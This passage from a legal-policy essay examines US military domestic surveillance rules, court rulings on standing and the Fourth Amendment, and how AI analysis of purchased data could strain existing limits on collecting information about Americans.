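The query rules are the most likely to stop the analyst. Searches must be relevant to the mission and as narrow as practicable, and components must document the basis for searches of unevaluated data that are intended to reveal information about U.S. persons. The Department of Defense (2021) added an annex with separate query rules for intercepted communications. A cautious lawyer might refuse the search because it concerns a domestic protest, but a less cautious one could allow it because protecting weapons shipments is an Army mission and the analyst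 didn't type in anyone's name.

A model could also weaken the limits on keeping and sharing information. An official must approve keeping information past five years, which was a meaningful check when analysts had to write each justification by hand. Just Security points out that a model could write them in bulk. If it wrote a million, an official spending 30 seconds on each would need about four years of full-time work to read them. The official would probably approve them in batches instead.

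When agencies share reports, they usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1." A reader who wants the name has to request it and give a reason. But a model with access to enough other reports may be able to work out who USP1 is without anyone requesting the name, so there would be no record of a request.

Training a model on the records raises a different problem. Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that the order and the guidelines under it assume information comes in separate items that someone can tag, search for and delete. A model instead stores its training data as changes to its numerical weights. Under interim guidance that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in November 2024, an agency that acquires a commercial model has not thereby "collected" everything the model learned from, but one that trains the model further on protected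 data must follow the usual rules on retention and queries. If the crane operator's messages were in that data, nobody could find and delete them five years later. The safest course would be to keep such data out of training. That would not affect the analyst's search, which needs no training.

### TALON

The directive's most serious test came after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Defense Department created the Counterintelligence Field Activity (CIFA) to coordinate the services' work against spies and terrorists. In May 2003 Deputy Secretary Paul Wolfowitz ordered units to send CIFA unverified reports of suspicious activity, called Threat and Local Observation Notices (TALON). They were much like the spot reports of the 1960s.

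In December 2005 NBC News obtained a list of about 1,500 of these incidents. One was a gathering at a Quaker meeting house in Lake Worth, Florida, to plan a protest against military recruiting in high schools. The department then reviewed the database. According to an internal memo that the ACLU obtained, the database held about 13,000 entries, and 2,821 of them involved Americans. The department deleted 1,131 of those, including 186 on protests or demonstrations against the military.

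The department's inspector general reported in June 2007 that gathering the reports had been legal because they served law enforcement and the protection of bases, which Directive 5200.27 allows. But CIFA had not reviewed them within 90 days to decide which to keep, as the directive had required for more than 25 years. The department's database made these reviews nearly impossible because it could not show which entries contained information on U.S. persons or were due for review, and analysts could not delete entries.

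The rules did have some effect. The deleted reports on protests made up only about one in 70 entries, and there is no sign that CIFA graded people on their character or collected their psychiatric histories. The department restricted TALON to international terrorism in 2006, closed it in September 2007 and shut down CIFA the next year. But the department started its review because of a leak to a television network, after the directive's checks had failed to catch the problem for more than two years.

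### Planes over the protests of 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, National Guard crews flew RC-26B planes, which carry video and infrared cameras, over Minneapolis, Phoenix, Washington and a suburb of Sacramento. In August, the Air Force's inspector general reported that the crews had not broken the rules against gathering intelligence on Americans. They had told the authorities about fires and the movement of crowds, and their cameras were not good enough to identify anyone.

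The inspector general found that the Guard had failed to ask the secretary of defense for approval, because its leaders did not consider the plane an intelligence asset. Paperwork for the Phoenix flights also listed deterring protests as one of the plane's uses. The inspector general concluded that the military may never use its equipment to deter lawful protest.

The finding that the crews had not gathered intelligence on anyone depended on the quality of the cameras. Software can identify someone without seeing a face by following a dot from the crowd to a front door and looking up the address. If the Guard flew the same mission with the same equipment on the plane, but used such software on the video or gave the video to someone who had it, the inspector general would have to reconsider the finding.

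### The Dutch army's data unit

The Netherlands had a similar case under different rules. In March 2020 the Dutch army set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC) to help commanders and civil authorities understand the pandemic. Its staff gathered news and social media posts about unrest, disinformation and groups that opposed the government's measures, and sent out reports. The army reasoned, much as the US Army had in 1967, that it might have to help and so needed to know what was going on.

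The newspaper *NRC* exposed the unit in November 2020, and Defense Minister Ank Bijleveld stopped its work within two weeks. A commission led by law professor Jan Brouwer later concluded that the unit had no legal basis. The Dutch army may act at home only when civil authorities ask for its help. Data protection law also covers personal information posted publicly, so the army needed a legal ground to keep even public posts. Under the American manual, a post's public availability is itself a ground for collecting it.

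The Dutch rules were no better than the American ones at preventing the monitoring, and journalists again had to expose it. But once they had, the minister could not defend the unit on the grounds that everything it read was public.

### Troops in cities and new presidential orders

After sending Guard troops to Los Angeles, President Trump ordered them to Washington, Memphis, Portland and Chicago, though courts blocked or limited some of the deployments. This matters for surveillance because the Defense Department's rules let it gather information on direct threats to its personnel on duty. People who threaten a fenced base are fairly easy to tell apart from everyone else, but soldiers on a street corner could plausibly ask for information about anyone in the neighborhood.

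In September 2025 *The Washington Post* reported on internal documents in which the Guard tracked what people posted about its presence in Washington and how much of it was negative. Counting opinions is ordinary public relations work and doesn't identify anyone. There is no public evidence that the Guard went further, but someone who already had the posts could find out who wrote them by asking one more question.

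That same month, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), on domestic terrorism and organized political violence. It directs the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate the networks behind such violence, which it associates with views including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, and extremism on migration, race and gender. The memorandum mainly directs civilian departments, and it cannot override the First Amendment. But military investigators serve on the task forces, and Directive 5200.27 lets the Defense Department report threats to the police. If officials come to see certain opinions as signs of a threat, military personnel could report more people without any change to military rules. The Church Committee described something similar happening after President Roosevelt told the FBI to investigate "subversive activities" without defining them.

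The rules on AI have changed more directly. In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, with a framework that prohibited some uses, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the Biden memorandum as outdated and says it burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates." The new memorandum also directs the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

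NSPM-11 requires agencies to use AI in ways consistent with constitutional rights and privacy law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum tells agencies little about how to do this. The details were supposed to come in a new framework, due in September 2026. In June, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) listed the framework's themes as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, and advised contractors to watch for its publication. As of early December there appears to be no public copy, and the framework may be late or classified. Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that in November experts urged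 the Pentagon's AI office, which had just been renamed on Trump's orders, to tell the public as much as it used to.

The 2024 framework might not have helped much with the crane operator, since the analyst could have cited the weapons shipments as well as the protest. Just Security also faults it for not addressing how models undermine the rules on retention, masking and queries. But the framework, which lasted less than two years, was public and listed things the military could not do with AI.

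### Is mass surveillance already forbidden?

The Pentagon argues that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, so suppliers do not need to add their own restrictions and should let the military use AI for "any lawful purpose." The case for this is better than its critics usually admit. The department has had a general ban on collecting information about civilians since 1971. Its intelligence components can collect information on a U.S. person only if they have a mission that calls for it and the information fits a permitted category, and the secretary of defense cannot loosen their procedures without the attorney general's approval. NSA training material covers Executive Order 12333 and the rules for reporting questionable activities. Nobody has exposed a military program like the Army's in the half century since the ban, and TALON was far smaller and ended within two years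 of its exposure. It is also reasonable to say that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how a country defends itself.

OpenAI accepted much of this argument. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* quotes its contract, which relies on the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and the department's directives, and rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

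These military rules regulate purposes and categories, but none limits how many people an agency may watch. A component with a foreign intelligence purpose could buy location records on most of the country, search them with a model, and treat the result as constrained monitoring because it had followed the procedures. A 2024 intelligence community framework adds safeguards for sensitive purchased data but does not ban buying it. Pentagon negotiators asked Anthropic to let them analyze commercial data that included records of where Americans went and what they browsed, according to EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, citing *The New York Times*. That request is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rules already forbid this kind of analysis, though officials may have objected on principle to a supplier's veto without having any such project in mind.

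The president can also set the rules aside without telling anyone. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed that a classified Justice Department opinion had concluded that a president who departs from an executive order modifies or waives it rather than violating it. On that view, a president could waive the limits in Executive Order 12333 while the published text stayed the same, much as the Army's classified amendment in 1970 waived limits in its letter. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Enforcement falls largely to officials inside the executive branch, such as the inspectors general. Trump dismissed several of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

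The rules are still worth having. They probably stop an officer from opening a file on someone merely for speaking at a rally, and they gave the inspector general a standard for faulting the Counterintelligence Field Activity (CIFA). They would restrain a program much less if senior officials wanted it and could connect it to a mission.

Some fixes would need Congress. Just Security proposes requiring agencies to show that their limits on retention, masking and queries still work when they use LLMs. A House intelligence bill in the 119th Congress included a requirement to purge public and purchased data on U.S. persons that agencies had picked up incidentally. Congress could also revive S. 2318, which would let people sue and would take the decision away from the department. The secretary of defense and the attorney general could make a narrower fix without Congress by amending the manual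 so that a model's inference about an identifiable American counts as collection. The analyst at the port would then need a permitted category and a mission for the crane operator's name, as if an agent had gone out to get it. Later secretaries and attorneys general could reverse the amendment the same way.

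## Can people who are watched go to court?

On February 17, 1970, a month after Pyle's magazine article came out, Arlo Tatum and other civilians and groups that the Army had watched sued Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird. They asked a federal court in Washington to declare the surveillance unconstitutional and order the Army to stop. They knew little about the program beyond what they had read, and their complaint acknowledged that its main facts came from the article.

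A court can impose limits that the Defense Department cannot rewrite. But Article III of the Constitution allows federal courts to decide only actual disputes, so anyone who sues must have standing. This means they must have a real injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A judge who finds no standing dismisses the case without deciding whether the defendant broke the law.

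### Laird v. Tatum

The plaintiffs brought former intelligence agents to the hearing in April 1970 to testify about the scope of the program. According to Vagle, Judge George Hart refused to hear any of them, concluded from the papers that the Army was doing nothing more intrusive than clipping news reports, and dismissed the case. Hart had asked the plaintiffs' lawyer what frightened his clients. The lawyer answered that in some future disorder the Army might arrive with its list of troublemakers and put them in military prisons. Hart replied that judges could still order the release of anyone held unlawfully. The lawyer said his clients weren't sure what the Army had in mind, and that this uncertainty chilled them.

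The appeals court reversed Hart in 1971. Judge Malcolm Wilkey accepted that nobody had shown that the Army had acted against the plaintiffs or broken the law to get its information. But the plaintiffs claimed that the Army was collecting far more than its mission required. If they were right, Wilkey reasoned, the system itself was wrongful and was already discouraging lawful speech. He also thought the files threatened free speech more in the Army's hands than they would in a civilian agency's. He sent the case back to Hart to hear evidence.

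The Army appealed to the Supreme Court. Twenty-nine former intelligence agents filed a brief describing undercover work that went well beyond clipping newspapers, including a stakeout of Martin Luther King Jr.'s grave to record its visitors. Senator Ervin argued before the justices on behalf of the Unitarian Universalist Association, according to *Laird v. Tatum* (1972).

In June 1972 the Court ruled for the Army by five votes to four. Burger's argument for the majority runs as follows:

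1. A federal court can review what the executive does only for someone whom it has directly injured or is about to injure.
2. A chilling effect can count as an injury, but in the Court's earlier cases the government had regulated, forbidden or compelled something. Arizona had refused to admit a lawyer to the bar because she would not list the organizations she had belonged to, and New York had fired teachers over their political associations.
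3. The Army had done nothing of the kind to the plaintiffs. They objected to the existence of its files and feared what it might do with them later.
4. That fear is a "subjective 'chill'" and cannot take the place of a specific harm, present or threatened.
5. Without an injury, the plaintiffs were asking a judge to investigate the Army and decide how much information it needed. That is a job for Congress, which has committees and controls the money.

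In a footnote, Burger doubted that the plaintiffs were chilled at all. Their lawyer had conceded that the plaintiffs were "not people, obviously, who are cowed and chilled" and said they represented millions of less courageous Americans. Burger answered that nobody may sue over someone else's injury. This leaves few possible plaintiffs, since people frightened enough to have been injured are unlikely to sue the Army.

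The second premise accurately described the earlier cases. Vento (1973), in *Constitutional Law*, found that nearly all of them involved punishment, compulsion or a threat to publish people's names, and that the Court had never before considered a program that demanded nothing from anyone. The majority also worried that if disliking a program were enough, anyone could sue any agency. An appeals court had warned in 1969 that judges would end up reviewing a large share of the government's policies.

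The third premise is much weaker because Hart had allowed little evidence into the record. Burger relied on the Army's statement that its 1,000 or so agents spent 94 percent of their time on other work, and concluded that the operation was hardly "massive." He also repeated the Army's assurance that it had kept a copy of all the relevant records it destroyed, although no full copy of the incident file at Fort Holabird survives. The plaintiffs could have tested these statements only at a hearing, which the majority denied them. Burger's alternative worked only in part, because Congress exposed the program but never passed Ervin's bill to forbid another one.

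Justice William Douglas, joined by Thurgood Marshall, thought the surveillance was plainly unlawful. The Constitution lets Congress raise armies and make rules for them, which he read as a power to govern soldiers, not civilians. The Court had already barred the military from trying civilians by court-martial in peacetime, and Douglas thought the military had no greater power to watch them than to try them. He thought people should not have to lose a job or a reputation before suing, because that requirement would "immunize from judicial scrutiny all surveillance activities."

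Justice William Brennan, joined by Marshall and Potter Stewart, made a narrower argument, which he took from Wilkey. Most of the plaintiffs, or the groups they belonged to, were in the Army's files, and that was their complaint. They might not be able to prove their case, but they were "entitled to try." Disliking the program would not have been enough to sue, since a plaintiff would still have needed to be in the files.

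### Justice Rehnquist's vote

William Rehnquist, who cast one of the five votes, had joined the Court that January from the Justice Department, where he had run the Office of Legal Counsel. In 1971 he testified at Ervin's hearings that the Army's surveillance was legal. He mentioned Tatum's lawsuit by name and said that private citizens could not sue to stop the executive from gathering information if it had not compelled them to do anything or taken action against them. The majority later took nearly the same position.

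After the decision, the plaintiffs asked Rehnquist to disqualify himself. He refused in a 16-page memorandum that October, though he conceded that fair-minded judges might disagree. One of his reasons was that a tie would have left the legal question unsettled. Vagle calls this clearly wrong, because a tie would have left Wilkey's ruling in place and sent the case back to Hart, and the justices could have reviewed it later with a full record. Rehnquist was right that a tie sets no national precedent, but the lack of evidence in the case was a reason to wait before setting one.

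In 1974 Congress rewrote the law on disqualifying judges. Federal judges must now step aside if they expressed an opinion on the merits of the particular case while working for the government. Rehnquist would have had difficulty hearing *Laird* under that law. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Laird v. Tatum*, his participation in the case came up again at his confirmation hearings for chief justice in 1986.

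### What later courts did with the rule

Lower courts soon applied Laird to the police. About a month after the decision, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by demonstrators in Richmond, Virginia. Police had photographed protesters, and people entering and leaving a church meeting, for files they shared with other agencies. The court held that feeling "nervous" was not an injury. In 1973 Judge James Oakes argued in a dissent that Laird should cover only general surveillance in which nobody has misused the information, but few judges adopted his reading.

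The NSA's surveillance programs after September 11, 2001, were harder to challenge because people could not find out whether the agency had intercepted their calls. In ACLU v. NSA (2007), journalists, academics and lawyers who regularly spoke to people overseas challenged the agency's warrantless wiretapping. A federal appeals court in Ohio dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. Judge Alice Batchelder added that wiretaps are always secret, so a warrant would not have made them any less afraid. Daniel Solove, a law professor, disagrees on TeachPrivacy. He argues that warrants exist to assure people that nobody will search them without a judge's approval, and that losing this assurance is the injury. He adds that Laird concerned mostly public events, while the NSA was listening to private conversations.

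The Supreme Court made the rule stricter in Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), a challenge to Section 702. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups said they often talked to foreigners whom the government was likely to target. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that a future injury must be "certainly impending." The plaintiffs' fear depended on five guesses: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use Section 702 to do so, that the FISA court would approve, that the interception would succeed, and that the plaintiffs would be on the line. Some plaintiffs had flown abroad to avoid using the telephone, but Alito held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may not come. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer thought the interceptions were at least as likely as most future events that people confidently expect.

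The ACLU did better two years later because Edward Snowden had leaked a secret court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA the metadata of all its customers' calls, and the ACLU was a customer. In ACLU v. Clapper (2015), the government argued that nobody was injured unless an analyst had looked at their records. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed, holding that the ACLU could challenge the collection of its records whether or not anyone read them. The court also noted that the NSA's computers went through every record in the database, including the ACLU's, each time an analyst ran a search. It said that using a machine might make the search less intrusive, but the ACLU could still object to it. The court ruled that the program was illegal.

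That August the appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a suit over the same program. The plaintiffs were customers of Verizon Wireless, which the leaked order did not name, and the court lifted an injunction they had won.

For people who want to sue over their records in a government database, the most difficult precedent is TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a case against a credit bureau. TransUnion compared customers' first and last names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked any match on their credit reports. Sergio Ramirez learned of his mark when a car dealer refused to sell to him, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses had standing to seek damages over the false marks. The other 6,332 did not, although TransUnion's files also wrongly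 flagged them as possible terrorists. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared such a file to an insulting letter that its author keeps in a desk drawer.

### Evidence that the government will not produce

A person who has standing in principle may still be unable to prove it, because the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. If there is, the judge excludes the evidence however badly the plaintiff needs it, and dismisses the case if it cannot go on without that evidence.

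The Supreme Court set out these rules in United States v. Reynolds (1953), a suit by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. The Court did not read the accident report before letting the Air Force withhold it. The report, which became public about half a century later, described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret.

People who sued over the NSA's watch list also lost because of the privilege. In Halkin v. Helms (1978), antiwar activists wanted to know whether the agency had intercepted their messages. The appeals court in Washington let the government refuse to answer, even though the Church Committee had already described the program publicly.

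In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Brown*, a suit over military domestic intelligence, judges disagreed even about releasing the Army's old rules. The trial judge found that some Army regulations and a field manual contained no state secrets. Two appeals judges blocked their release on other grounds. A third read the documents privately and agreed with the trial judge, partly because the government said that all such intelligence work had ended in 1971. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the question.

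The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has come closest to showing that a plaintiff can exchange so many messages with people around the world that the NSA must have copied some of them from the internet's main cables. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Virginia allowed its lawsuit to proceed on this argument. In 2021 the same court ended the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

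### Recent suits over monitoring speech

Most of the recent cases come from noncitizens and organizations that work with them. In June 2025 a judge in Washington dismissed a First Amendment challenge to a rule requiring student visa applicants to open their social media accounts to review. Inside Higher Ed reported that the judge found the plaintiffs lacked standing.

In April 2026 the Supreme Court decided a case that did not involve surveillance but helped people who were suing over it. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a religious center that counsels pregnant women against abortion, for the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of donors. Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026) notes that the state denied any chilling effect. The justices unanimously ruled that First Choice could sue. *First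 Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026) explains that the subpoena was an injury as soon as the state issued it, before any court had enforced it, because it would deter donors.

Three labor unions quickly cited that decision in their suit over the government's alleged use of AI to monitor what noncitizens post online. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* lists two more rulings they later sent the judge. One was *CITR v Rubio* (2026), about a State Department policy against foreigners the department accuses of helping to censor Americans. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that a judge temporarily blocked the policy because it probably targeted protected viewpoints. The other was *Stanford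 Daily v. Rubio* (2026), in which a student newspaper challenged the government's power to deport noncitizens and revoke visas over speech. The judge in that case had earlier found that the plaintiffs' claims were enough to establish standing at the start of the lawsuit.

On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that the unions had standing, both for themselves and on behalf of their members. *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026), by one of the unions' lawyers, describes this as their first major ruling. The case is still at an early stage. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the plaintiffs' claims are true, so the unions will eventually have to prove that the program works as they say. The government could still claim that the details are secret.

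These decisions are consistent with Laird. A subpoena compels someone to hand over information, and the noncitizens fear deportation or the loss of a visa, which officials have publicly threatened. A citizen whom the Army secretly watches has neither a subpoena nor a threatened penalty to show a judge. The public threats made the government's program easier to challenge in court, so a program that officials never mentioned would be much harder to challenge.

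### When software scores everyone

Suppose the Army bought records on all 340 million people in the country and had a model score each person from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to join a violent protest. Analysts look only at the 1,000 highest scores. The nurse who parked outside the library has a score of 61, and nobody ever looks at it. Then a memo describing the program leaks, and the nurse sues.

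The nurse's case is stronger than any of the earlier ones in one respect, because the program covers everyone. The nurse does not have to guess about being included, as the plaintiffs did in Clapper v. Amnesty International. Brennan would have let the nurse sue, since the nurse is in the files. So would the New York appeals court, which let the ACLU object to a computer's search of its records. The Army has also used the nurse's records to form a judgment about the nurse, rather than only storing them.

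But the government could answer that the nurse's score, like a letter left in a desk drawer, has harmed no one. In TransUnion, 6,332 people could not sue for damages over files that wrongly linked them to terrorism, so it is hard to see how someone could sue over a middling score that no person has read. The New York decision came six years before TransUnion and does not bind courts elsewhere. It also treated the NSA's demand for phone records as a possible seizure, whereas the Army in this example bought its records from willing sellers. The government could also argue that a complaint shared by the whole population belongs in Congress, but that argument is weaker because the Supreme Court held in FEC v. Akins (1998) that many people can share an injury as long as it is concrete.

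Under TransUnion, a plaintiff who wants an order to stop the program, rather than money, may still sue over a risk of harm if that risk is imminent and substantial. If the Army flagged everyone above a certain score, and the test wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100, the nurse's risk each time would be 1 percent. If the Army ran the test every month for five years and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 45 percent. But repeated tests tend to make the same mistakes, so the Army would flag some people repeatedly and most others never. The nurse would have to see the model to learn which group to expect to be in, and the Army would probably call the model a state secret.

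The nurse would probably lose under current law. Someone the Army had flagged and reported to an employer would have a better case, but might never learn why they lost the job. The Army could also avoid keeping scores by storing only the records and having the model answer analysts' questions as they ask them. Nobody would then have a score to complain about until an analyst asked.

### Letting people sue by statute

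Ervin's second bill would have let people sue over military surveillance. Two later bills, neither of which passed, would have made it easier to challenge government surveillance in court. Senators Ron Wyden and Rand Paul introduced the USA RIGHTS Act in 2017 in response to Clapper v. Amnesty International. It would have let people challenge Section 702 surveillance if they had good reason to expect it and had taken reasonable steps to avoid it. The State Secrets Protection Act, first introduced in 2008, would have required judges to look at the evidence themselves when the government claimed the state secrets privilege.

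Solove proposes borrowing a rule from other First Amendment cases that lets people challenge a law for restricting too much speech, even if the law could properly apply to them. Plaintiffs would not have to prove that they personally had been chilled. A court would ask whether the program captured a large amount of protected speech and association, and if so, whether the government had a strong enough reason and had kept the program narrow. He wants judges to adopt this rule, but Congress could also enact it. It would suit population monitoring well because the main objection to such a program is its breadth.

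Any such law would have to satisfy TransUnion. Congress can give people a right to sue, but a plaintiff in federal court must still have a concrete harm that resembles one courts have traditionally recognized. Intrusion into private affairs is one such harm, and a federal appeals court has held that even a few unwanted text messages can qualify. A law that forbade the military to compile profiles of people's politics, and described the profile as an intrusion, would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. It would be vulnerable because the nurse, unlike someone who receives a text message, would have noticed nothing before the leak.

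Congress could make it easier for people who are watched to sue by giving them a right to ask whether they are in a file. In Akins the Court held that voters had standing because they had been denied information that a law entitled them to. A refusal to answer could therefore itself be an injury, although TransUnion makes this less certain if the person cannot show that the refusal had any consequences. The Privacy Act already lets people request their records, but agencies can exempt many intelligence files. Intelligence officials object, with good reason, that telling people whether they are in a file would warn real plotters. But if a program covers everyone, everyone gets the same answer, and a plotter learns only that the program exists. Agencies could confirm that the program exists and still keep individual scores secret.

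## Does the Fourth Amendment cover data the government buys?

If a court let the nurse sue over the Army's scores, the nurse would still have to show that the Army had broken the law. The nurse would probably argue that buying records on the whole population without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment. That argument depends largely on whether a purchase counts as a search. Resch reviewed the case law in *Surveillance for Sale* in mid-2026 and found no court that had directly decided this question.

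### Records about one suspect

Since 1967 the Supreme Court has held that officials conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In United States v. Miller (1976), federal agents investigating an unlicensed whiskey still obtained a suspect's checks and deposit slips from his banks, using subpoenas that no judge had approved. The Court held that he could not reasonably expect privacy in these records, because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), police investigating a robber's threatening calls to his victim had the telephone company record the numbers dialed from a suspect's home. The Court allowed this for the same reason.

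The rule from these cases, the third-party doctrine, extended an old principle that anyone who confides in an accomplice risks being reported to the police. The rule made sense partly because police access was limited. The police already had a suspect, they had to ask a company for each set of records, and they got a few months of payments or a list of phone numbers. The police also often need such records to gather enough evidence for a warrant. But Justice Brennan, dissenting in Miller, quoted a California court's warning that a person's bank records add up to "a virtual current biography."

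Congress added some protection in a 1986 law that generally bars phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process. But the law lets them give records other than the contents of messages to anyone else, and it does not restrict what those recipients do with them. A data broker can therefore obtain these records and sell them to the government, which the phone company could not do itself.

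### Carpenter and Chatrie

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), investigators looking into a string of store robberies obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The records located him about 101 times a day. A judge had approved the request under a statute that requires less evidence than a warrant does. By five votes to four, the Court held that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the records track people into homes and doctors' offices, and that police can use them to retrace anyone's movements because phone companies keep them on everyone. He also thought that people do not really choose to share their location with a phone company, since they can hardly live without a phone. Roberts called the decision narrow. It left Miller and Smith in place and, importantly for the military, did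 not consider techniques "involving foreign affairs or national security."

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned an investigation that began without a suspect. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and the police knew little about him except that he had seemed to be talking on a cell phone. They obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to produce data on every phone that had been within 150 meters of the building. Google's Location History service, which more than 500 million people had turned on, recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google gave the police an hour of records on 19 users, without names. The officers picked nine and received two hours of their movements, including those outside the 150-meter radius. They then picked three, including Okello Chatrie, and Google gave the police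 their names.

The government argued that the police had not needed a warrant, because two hours of data reveal little and Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, rejected both arguments. Even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and a two-hour limit restricts the police little if they can pick the two hours from a complete record. Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on, had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and had not disclosed in the prompt how often it would record their location. Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

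The justices voted six to three that the police had conducted a search, but they disagreed about more than that:

| Justices | Position |
|---|---|
| Kagan, Roberts, Kavanaugh | Obtaining the data was a search; the appeals court should decide whether the warrant was valid |
| Jackson, Sotomayor | Agreed, but would also have held the warrant invalid because it let officers choose whom to investigate further |
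| Gorsuch | It was a search because the data was Chatrie's property; the Court should abandon the third-party doctrine |
| Alito | It was not a search, and the Court should not have taken the case |
| Thomas | Joined only the part of Alito's dissent about not taking the case |
| Barrett | Accepted Carpenter and the decision to take the case, but thought this was not a search |

The decision does not mention data that the government buys. It also leaves open what kind of consent would let a company share or sell location data, as the law firm ZwillGen points out.

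The ruling will probably not help Chatrie. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees with Alito that courts will almost certainly admit the evidence because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Since July 2025 Google has stored Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Other companies, including Starbucks through its app, still collect precise locations. The ruling restrains the police more than intelligence units because the latter may never bring a case in which a court could exclude the evidence.

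### Adding harmless facts together

No single record showed that the nurse at the library was an organizer, but the linked records did. Without them, the Army might have had to search the nurse's home or messages to find out. Under the mosaic argument, courts should judge such facts together, so gathering many pieces of information can count as a search even if no piece would require a warrant on its own.

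The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument in 2010, in a case about police who had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. It reasoned that a month of trips reveals habits that no single trip does. The Supreme Court reviewed the case in United States v. Jones (2012) and ruled against the police because they had trespassed by attaching the device. Five justices, in separate opinions, also thought that long tracking intrudes on privacy. Justice Alito, one of the five, wrote that before computers such tracking was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken."

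The government has used the same reasoning to protect its own secrets. In Halkin v. Helms, the activists' suit over the NSA's watch list, the appeals court let it withhold even small details because intelligence analysts can piece them together, work the court called "akin to the construction of a mosaic." That makes it hard for the government to deny that harmless facts can also become revealing when its own agencies collect them.

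The main objection to this argument is that if lawful steps become a search at some unknown moment, the police cannot tell when they need a warrant. Kagan raised similar problems in Chatrie. If police could get six hours of location data without a warrant, could an officer ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30? Would state and federal investigators each get six hours? She was challenging the government's proposal to exempt short tracking, but her questions apply to any rule based on quantity. Her solution was to protect phone location records in any amount.

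This solution works only for phone location. Alito asked why a person should have a right to privacy in those records but not in bank records, which can also show a donation to a church or a visit to a psychiatrist. He also asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, find a test in Kagan's opinion that depends on how sensitive the data is and whether the customer wanted the company to see or use it. That test would probably protect web searches, but it's less clear whether it would protect card payments. Courts would still have to rule on each category of data separately, even though an analyst can combine them all at once.

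The lack of a set limit is a serious problem for a detective deciding whether to follow one car for a ninth day, but a much smaller one for a program that buys years of records on 340 million people, because the program would exceed any limit a court could plausibly set.

### Is a sale the same as consent?

Resch describes two main ways that brokers get location data. Some pay app developers to include the broker's code, which reports the phone's location. Others take part in the automated auctions for advertising space. When an app has space to fill, the auction may send the phone's coordinates and advertising ID to many possible buyers, and even losing bidders can keep the information. Brokers then combine data from many sources and resell it.

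Federal agencies argue that Carpenter concerned a demand for records, and that a purchase compels nobody. Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, makes the most careful case for this view, arguing that companies share authority over their business records with their customers and can let the government search them even if the customers object. He draws this from cases about shared homes, where one occupant can often let the police in. In his view, a voluntary sale shows consent, so the government may buy records that it would need a warrant to demand. ICE has also argued that the data raises no Fourth Amendment concern because it carries an advertising ID instead of a phone number. That argument is weak because, as Laperruque and Ringrose note, buyers can work out whose ID it is.

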